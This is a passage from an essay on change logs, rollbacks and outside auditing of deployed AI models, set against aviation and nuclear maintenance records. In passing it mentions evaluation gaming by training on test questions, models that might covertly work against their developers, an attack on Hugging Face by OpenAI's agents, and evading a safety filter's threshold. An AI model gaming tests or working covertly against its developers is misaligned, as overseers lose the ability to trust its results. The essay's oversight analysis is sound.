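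Most of this work concerns facts and dangerous knowledge, and a habit such as flattery may be easier or harder to remove. But fragility is a particular problem for a model like Composer, which goes through another round of training every few hours. A log entry should describe the behaviour as suppressed, not deleted, and record when the developer last tested for it.

The order of training matters too. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) studied how a model's history affects unlearning by training models in four stages and then trying to remove the safety data. As its title indicates, the paper argues that unlearning cannot generally produce a model equivalent to one retrained without the removed data. A developer that plans to remove data later should at least record the datasets and the order of the training stages.

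Saved checkpoints can help, though not automatically. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) tested an obvious way to use them with standard methods. The researchers applied unlearning to an earlier checkpoint, measured how the weights moved, and made the same movement in the current model:

new weights = current weights + α × (earlier weights after unlearning − earlier weights)

They chose the step size, α, by testing several values. On a model with about a billion parameters, taking this step usually worked worse than applying the standard method directly to the current model. The paper's own method, which also uses earlier checkpoints, did better.

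A developer with very good records could avoid approximation by going back to the checkpoint before the fake ratings and repeating every later update without them. For Cursor, repeating a week would mean about 34 updates, far less work than starting again. But even a perfect replay would not recreate the model that would have existed without the bad batch, because the later feedback came from people reacting to checkpoints the batch had already influenced. If the batch had made Composer timid, users would have spent the week responding to a timid model, and nobody can find out how they would have responded to a different one.

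### What a rollback leaves behind

Cursor counts an edit as a success if it stays in the user's code. If Cursor later withdraws the checkpoint that wrote the edit, the edit remains, and other programmers may already have built on it. Similarly, if people quit their jobs on a flattering chatbot's advice, the developer can't undo that by restoring the previous month's weights.

Some effects remain inside the AI system after a rollback. ChatGPT's notes about a user may come partly from conversations with a faulty version. Answers from one model can also end up in the training data for the next, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. The developer should therefore check which of the withdrawn version's outputs are still in use, including memories and training examples. If it stored a version number with every reply, it could also identify and warn the people who had received bad medical advice, instead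 of having to warn everyone who used the service that week.

Physical changes can be harder to reverse than software changes, but they are often easier to reverse one at a time. A mechanic can remove a new radio without disturbing the new tyres. The radio's mounting holes remain, and the mechanic may have to reinforce the metal around them, but the repair is sufficient if the aircraft again conforms to its approved design. Larger changes may be impractical to reverse. San Onofre's owner, for example, closed the plant without reinstalling its old steam generators.

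An AI developer has almost the opposite problem. It can restore an earlier version of a model exactly, but it struggles to remove the effect of one piece of feedback from the current version. The objection that model updates are irreversible is therefore largely right about individual pieces of feedback, though wrong about complete checkpoints.

### Keeping old versions

A rollback is possible only if someone has kept the old version. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits Anthropic to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic presents this as a cheap way to keep its options open. Making a model available to the public costs much more, and the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models on offer.

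Anthropic usually withdraws old models, but it has made one exception. When it retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, it kept the model available to paying users of its chatbot and, on request, to software developers. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not commit Anthropic to doing the same for other models.

The preservation promise covers only weights. The rest of an old system, such as its prompt and filters, takes much less space but is easier to lose. A company that releases checkpoints every few hours would also have to decide which ones count as released models. If each checkpoint were one terabyte (an assumed size), a year of Composer checkpoints would need about 1,750 terabytes. The company could keep every checkpoint for a month or two, and after that keep only one a week, plus any that had caused an incident.

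OpenAI's policies for software developers deal mainly with how much notice it gives before withdrawing a model. It promises at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster action. Preview models may get only two weeks. When OpenAI withdraws a base model, customers also lose the versions they have fine-tuned from it. The last two dated text versions of GPT-4o are due to shut down on January 14, 2027, three months after OpenAI announced the shutdown.

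Some versions were never available to customers in a fixed form. In March 2025, OpenAI said it planned to release the improved GPT-4o then in ChatGPT as a dated model. According to Wu, it never did, and in February 2026 it withdrew "chatgpt-4o-latest", the moving name developers had used to reach the later versions. The most recent fixed version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024. OpenAI still offers a moving name, "chat-latest", and replaced the model behind it on October 7, 2026, so a researcher who used that name in September could not repeat the experiment on the same model in November.

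### The reaction to GPT-4o's withdrawal

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it within days after users objected. It removed the model again on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that complaints about its first removal had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI then removed GPT-5.1, one of the replacements, on March 11, about four months after its launch, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

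A share of 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and it may understate demand. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes campaigners' objections that free users could not choose GPT-4o and that ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5. A petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures by October 11, 2026.

Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts that used the campaign's hashtag on the social network X between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted them by topic and argument. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship with it, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. People who liked GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag, so these figures describe the campaigners, not ChatGPT users in general.

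Users' complaints about losing GPT-4o were often practical. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that people had learned the model's quirks and built workflows around its particular outputs. An aircraft owner who likes an old model can usually keep flying it, using its manuals and maintenance record. ChatGPT's users didn't have GPT-4o's weights, so they had no way to keep the system their habits depended on.

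Developers also have good reasons to take an old model out of service. Several families sued OpenAI from August 2025, and plaintiffs in seven more lawsuits that November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. A developer can still store a retired model, much as an investigator might keep a failed engine part that nobody would install again. If a court or researcher later needs to know how GPT-4o behaved, the stored version would be far better evidence than anyone's description.

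Some campaigners now ask for little more than that. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of GPT-4o's March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not replied as of October 11.

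## Missing and false records, and how outsiders check them

Tracing a fault, rolling back an update and warning the people it affected all depend on complete and true records. Records can fail because someone did work without writing it down or wrote down work that nobody did, and both happened to one Boeing 737 within two weeks.

### Four missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 about six minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an emergency exit. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. Boeing had delivered the aircraft three months earlier.

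The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that four bolts were missing when the aircraft left the factory. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) explains that workers in Renton, Washington, had to remove the bolts to open the plug and reach five damaged rivets. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have cancelled the earlier approval of the plug, listed the steps for restoring the plug and specified who had to sign for each step. Investigators found no sign that anyone had written one.

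| September 2023 | Condition of the aircraft | What staff wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 6th | Rivets painted over | Contractors recorded new rivets. Boeing's quality staff recorded paint. |
| 17th | Rivets still damaged | A note in a tracking tool that any removal needed a removal record first |
| 18th | Plug open | No removal record |
| 19th | Plug closed without its bolts | Text messages about the cabin interior, with a photograph |
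| 20th | Wall panels covering the plug | A final signature on the job that included the rivets |

The most experienced member of the door team, who usually opened plugs, was on leave on the 18th and 19th. Nobody from the team was on duty when someone closed the plug. Investigators never learned who opened or closed it, and Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days.

The inspector who signed on the 20th checked that every listed step had a signature but did not look at the aircraft, so the check could not reveal a step missing from the list. The texted photograph shows three of the four bolt positions empty. It was a better record of the plug's condition than anything in the official system.

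Boeing's instructions for removal records were more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing revised them 11 times between 2013 and 2023, and an executive told investigators that additions meant to fix misunderstandings had made the instructions increasingly complex. AI developers could easily make the same mistake by adding more logging rules each time someone forgets an entry.

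The FAA had plenty of warning, because it and Boeing dealt with 16 compliance issues involving these instructions from 2018 to 2023. But in the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors carried out 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 suspected violations without citing the instructions in any of them. The NTSB concluded that the FAA's records systems could not identify repeated failures of a single process. The FAA also normally destroyed enforcement records five years after closing a case. In the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA".

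### False entries

The false rivet entry was apparently a mistake. The contract mechanic said he had confused the aircraft with another he was working on that day. A contract inspector had also signed the entry, but this second signature from the contract staff did not prevent the error. Staff from a different company found it by looking at the rivets.

Deliberate falsification is harder to catch. In August 2002, Japan's nuclear regulator announced that Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) had falsified inspection records, in some cases to hide cracks in reactor parts. The regulator listed 29 suspected cases at 13 reactors, some from the 1980s, that its own inspectors had not found. An engineer who had inspected reactors for General Electric, a TEPCO contractor, had written to the Japanese government two years earlier, and officials had passed his name to TEPCO. By April 2003, TEPCO had shut down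 all 17 of its reactors for checks.

In 1991 and 1992, staff rigged a leak test of a reactor at Fukushima Daiichi by pumping air into the containment, which made it seem to leak less. An auditor who compared the written result with the instrument reading would have found that they matched. An AI developer could do something similar by training a model on the questions it will be tested on and then accurately recording its excellent score. To catch this, an outsider would need to know what was in the training data or test the model on questions the developer had never seen.

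### How nuclear inspectors use records

An inspector can find false entries by checking the records against the machine, and missing entries by examining the machine and looking for a record of the work done on it. The inspector at Renton did neither on September 20, because she checked paperwork only against other paperwork.

NRC resident inspectors work at the plants, where federal rule 10 CFR 50.70 gives them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". They inspect modifications every year, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. Regional staff also visit to examine a sample of changes, including some that the plant decided needed no 50.59 evaluation. Giving the NRC incomplete or inaccurate information can itself be a violation, even if the equipment works.

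When inspectors notice a fault, they check whether the plant had already recorded it, under the NRC procedure in force since September 2026. The procedure doesn't ask them to estimate how many faults are missing from the records, but the comparison makes a rough estimate possible. Suppose inspectors independently find 20 faults and the plant had recorded 15 of them. The plant's records would then contain about 75% of all faults, and if they listed 600, the true total would be roughly

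600 × 20 ÷ 15 = 800.

With a sample of only 20 faults, the recorded share could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 90%. The estimate also assumes that the faults inspectors notice are no easier for the plant to find than the rest. If some faults are hard for everyone to see, the true total is higher than the estimate. An auditor could make the same calculation for a chatbot by finding faults independently and checking how many the developer had logged.

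Inspectors may also read informal sources, such as temporary logs, standing orders to operators and databases at the company's head office. They can follow up concerns that employees raised confidentially. They must keep those concerns from anyone without a right to see them, a protection that TEPCO's whistleblower did not have.

The inspectors' time is limited. Each year they examine seven to nine issues per site in depth, which takes 90 to 110 hours. A team, usually of two people, also visits every three years. If a plant files 10,000 condition reports a year and 1% of them hide a serious mistake, nine reports chosen at random would include at least one of those mistakes only about 9% of the time:

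1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.09

Inspectors choose issues by risk instead of drawing them at random. This makes sense for safety, but it means the error rate in their sample is not a fair estimate of the rate across the whole plant.

In October 2016, as part of an agency-wide reassessment of its work, the NRC stopped reviewing plants' periodic summaries of their 50.59 evaluations, although plants still have to send them. Some headquarters staff thought the regional offices would take over the reviews, but regional staff had heard nothing official, and managers said no one would take them over because inspections were enough. The managers may have been right, since an inspector on site can see far more than a summary contains, but inspections cover a sample of changes, while the reports list evaluated changes from the whole period. Requiring an AI developer to file a log every quarter would achieve little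 if no one were assigned to read it.

### Do good records prevent accidents?

There is little measured evidence that keeping records leads to better maintenance. The Alaska Airlines investigation allows a small comparison. Boeing's system documented 62 openings or removals of door plugs on 28 aircraft since 2018. After the accident, the FAA ordered checks on 171 aircraft of the same type, probably including most of those 28, and every inspected plug had its four bolts. In the one opening known to have had no removal record, all four bolts were left out.

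This failure fits the idea that records prevent mistakes, but it is only one case. Nobody knows how many other undocumented openings caused no problems. The specialist who usually opened door plugs also usually wrote the records, so the documented jobs had both a more experienced worker and better paperwork. The NTSB blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight.

Comparing whole airlines or power plants would have similar problems, because a well-run organisation probably has both good records and good maintenance. Regulators can't easily make some airlines keep bad records as an experiment. The case for records therefore rests mostly on accident investigations and on how records can prevent failures, such as when a removal record triggers an inspection. An AI developer could test more directly whether records help by requiring full log entries from a randomly chosen half of its product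 teams and comparing how quickly each half finds planted faults.

After the accident, Boeing and its supplier also designed a plug with extra retaining devices. Workers cannot install the wall panels until these devices are engaged, so the design protects passengers even if someone forgets to make the record. Serving software that rejects unsigned prompts would similarly protect a chatbot's users.

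### Finding missing and rewritten log entries

AI developers can check for missing records much more easily than Boeing can. A factory can't photograph every bolt every hour, but software can hash a chatbot's weights, prompt, settings, tools and filters every hour and compare the hashes with the latest log entry. If a hash has changed and there is no new entry, a record is missing. The developer would also have to run the check on experiments and partial releases, since different users may have different versions.

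Hashes can protect old entries too. The software puts the hash of each entry into the next one, so that

hash of entry 8 = H(text of entry 8 + hash of entry 7),

where H is the hash function. If someone rewrites entry 7, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 8. A determined insider could recompute every later hash, but not if the developer had already sent the latest hash to an outside inspector or published it. Neither step would give away the text of the entry.

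Neither method ensures that an entry is true. A hash chain would have preserved the false rivet entry unchanged, with two signatures on it. Someone still has to test whether an update did what was recorded.

### Detecting an unannounced change from outside

A user who can't see the log can still test whether a model has changed by asking it the same questions on two dates. The answers will vary by chance even if the model hasn't changed, so the user has to compare the two sets of answers statistically. *Model Equality Testing*, a 2025 conference paper by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, presents a way to do this.

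Their best method measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which the text matches. If *x* stands for answers from the first date and *y* for answers from the second, the difference between the collections is

D = average similarity within *x* + average similarity within *y* − 2 × average similarity between *x* and *y*.

If the model hasn't changed, two answers from different dates should be about as similar as two from the same date, so D should be close to zero. To find out how large D must be to count as evidence of a change, a tester can mix all the answers together, split them at random into two groups, and recalculate D, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of these splits give a D as large as the original, the tester concludes that the model has changed. When the model hasn't changed, this test gives a false alarm about 5% of the time.

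The researchers tried their test on models they had altered in known ways, for example by retraining them or storing the weights less precisely. With an average of ten answers per question, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta published.

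These error rates are good enough for one comparison but awkward for constant monitoring. Suppose a developer makes four unannounced changes in a year and a watchdog tests the model daily (the scenario is invented, but the error rates come from the study):

| | Real changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One test a day | 3.1 | 18 |
| Each alarm confirmed by a second, independent test | 2.4 | 0.9 |

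A second test removes most false alarms but misses more real changes. The watchdog could reduce both errors by collecting more answers, at greater cost.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) describes a newer way for outsiders to detect changes to a model. The method requests a single token and tracks the probabilities the model gives to possible tokens. It could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It works only if the developer reveals those probabilities, and many chatbot interfaces don't show them.

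Tests of this kind can't show which part of the system changed, or why. A new prompt, a stricter filter and a retrained model could all trigger the same alarm. With ChatGPT, the tester would need a blank account so that memory doesn't affect the answers. The method is most useful for models that developers promise to keep fixed. An alarm would mean very little for Cursor's Composer, which changes every few hours.

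### What a transparency index can measure

Outsiders can also compare how much developers publish. Developers averaged 40 points out of 100 in the December 2025 edition of Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Part of the fall in the average came from questions and companies that Stanford had added.

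These totals cover much more than changes, including training data, computing power and use. The first edition, in 2023, had separate questions on whether developers disclosed how they numbered versions, kept a change log and withdrew old models. But someone who scores published documents can't tell whether a change log is complete. At Renton, a scorer would have given credit for the detailed removal procedure without being able to tell whether removals were recorded.

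The index can still identify statements that are too vague to be useful. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero for explaining how it acquired training data for its o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI had listed public information, data from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. A user could learn from this that people's conversations may have shaped the model, but not how OpenAI chose those conversations or which version they affected.

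### Evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six people from METR, the evaluation organisation, access to its internal systems. They have company equipment and office space, and can use nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions.

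OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involves Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, says that Transluce's access is not comparable to that.

| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
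|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Federal rule | Agreement with the company | Agreement with the company | Agreement with the company |
| Length | Continuous | Began in October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks |
| What they may see | Whatever regular plant employees can | Nearly the same systems as the company's risk team | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and records of training interventions | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
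| Limits on publication | The NRC publishes its reports but can withhold trade secrets | Required redactions | Redactions, and restrictions on what employees tell them | Redactions, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Are change records in scope? | Yes | Not a stated subject | Partly | Not a stated subject |

The "training intervention records" that OpenAI promised Apollo are the closest of these materials to a maintenance record. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's stated purpose, which is to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo could use the records to check whether a training change rewarded such behaviour. Under the published plans, no one is responsible for checking whether OpenAI has logged every change to ChatGPT, or whether its entries about user feedback are true.

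Access during training is still valuable. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished checkpoint could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An inspector who saw only the final model would be in the same position as one who saw the Boeing only after its wall panels were installed.

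Informal records are harder for the assessors to reach. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

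Employees can be wrong, so there is good reason to check what they say before publishing it. But the only known photograph of the empty bolt positions was in private messages, and a contractor exposed TEPCO's false records. Many employees would probably hesitate to report a missing log entry if the company had to take part in the conversation.

The arrangement at Anthropic has already let an outsider find an omission in a public report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that Anthropic's public report in August 2026 put the speed-up of its research from AI at less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to the twofold threshold.

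In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report could not have compared the models with that threshold.

### Trade secrets and privacy

Developers have real reasons not to publish everything. A rival could copy the weighting of a reward signal, and an attacker who knew the exact threshold of a safety filter could stay just below it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both kinds of reason for sharing such information with evaluators instead of the public.

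Logs can also expose users' private information. A complaint about drug advice may include someone's diagnosis, and even a summary can identify people if only three customers reported the fault. But a log rarely needs the original complaint. It can give an issue number, a rough count and a short description, while an inspector checks a sample of the originals on the company's premises. The developer should tell users that an inspector may read their complaints.

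Confidential inspection is a reasonable middle course, though readers have to trust an inspector whose evidence they can't see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, which is much better than silence, but outside experts cannot check its reasoning.

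Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on this kind of private judgment. She argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for auditors to have settled methods, and that researchers can't develop safety standards from evidence they can't see. Her argument is strong for predictions of catastrophe, where two competent evaluators could read the same evidence differently.

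Whether every change to a system prompt between March and June has a log entry is mostly a factual question. An inspector could compare hashes of the prompts with the log and publish the answer without revealing any prompt. Judging whether an entry gives the true reason for a change is harder, but the inspector could at least read the original complaints and talk to the engineer who made it.

A developer could therefore publish the date of each change, the affected models, the part of the system that changed and the main measured effects, and show inspectors the rest. Transluce's agreement also lets OpenAI request redactions in the public report, but a board committee that oversees safety gets the full version, so managers can't hide an embarrassing finding from everyone above them.

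Inspectors sometimes need secrecy too, because a developer that knows the test questions can train on them. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes cryptographic methods that let an evaluator test a model without showing the developer the questions. For one biosecurity benchmark, the secure computation took just over a minute. If a developer logs that its chatbot now omits drug warnings in only one of 1,500 answers, an inspector could use this approach to check the figure.
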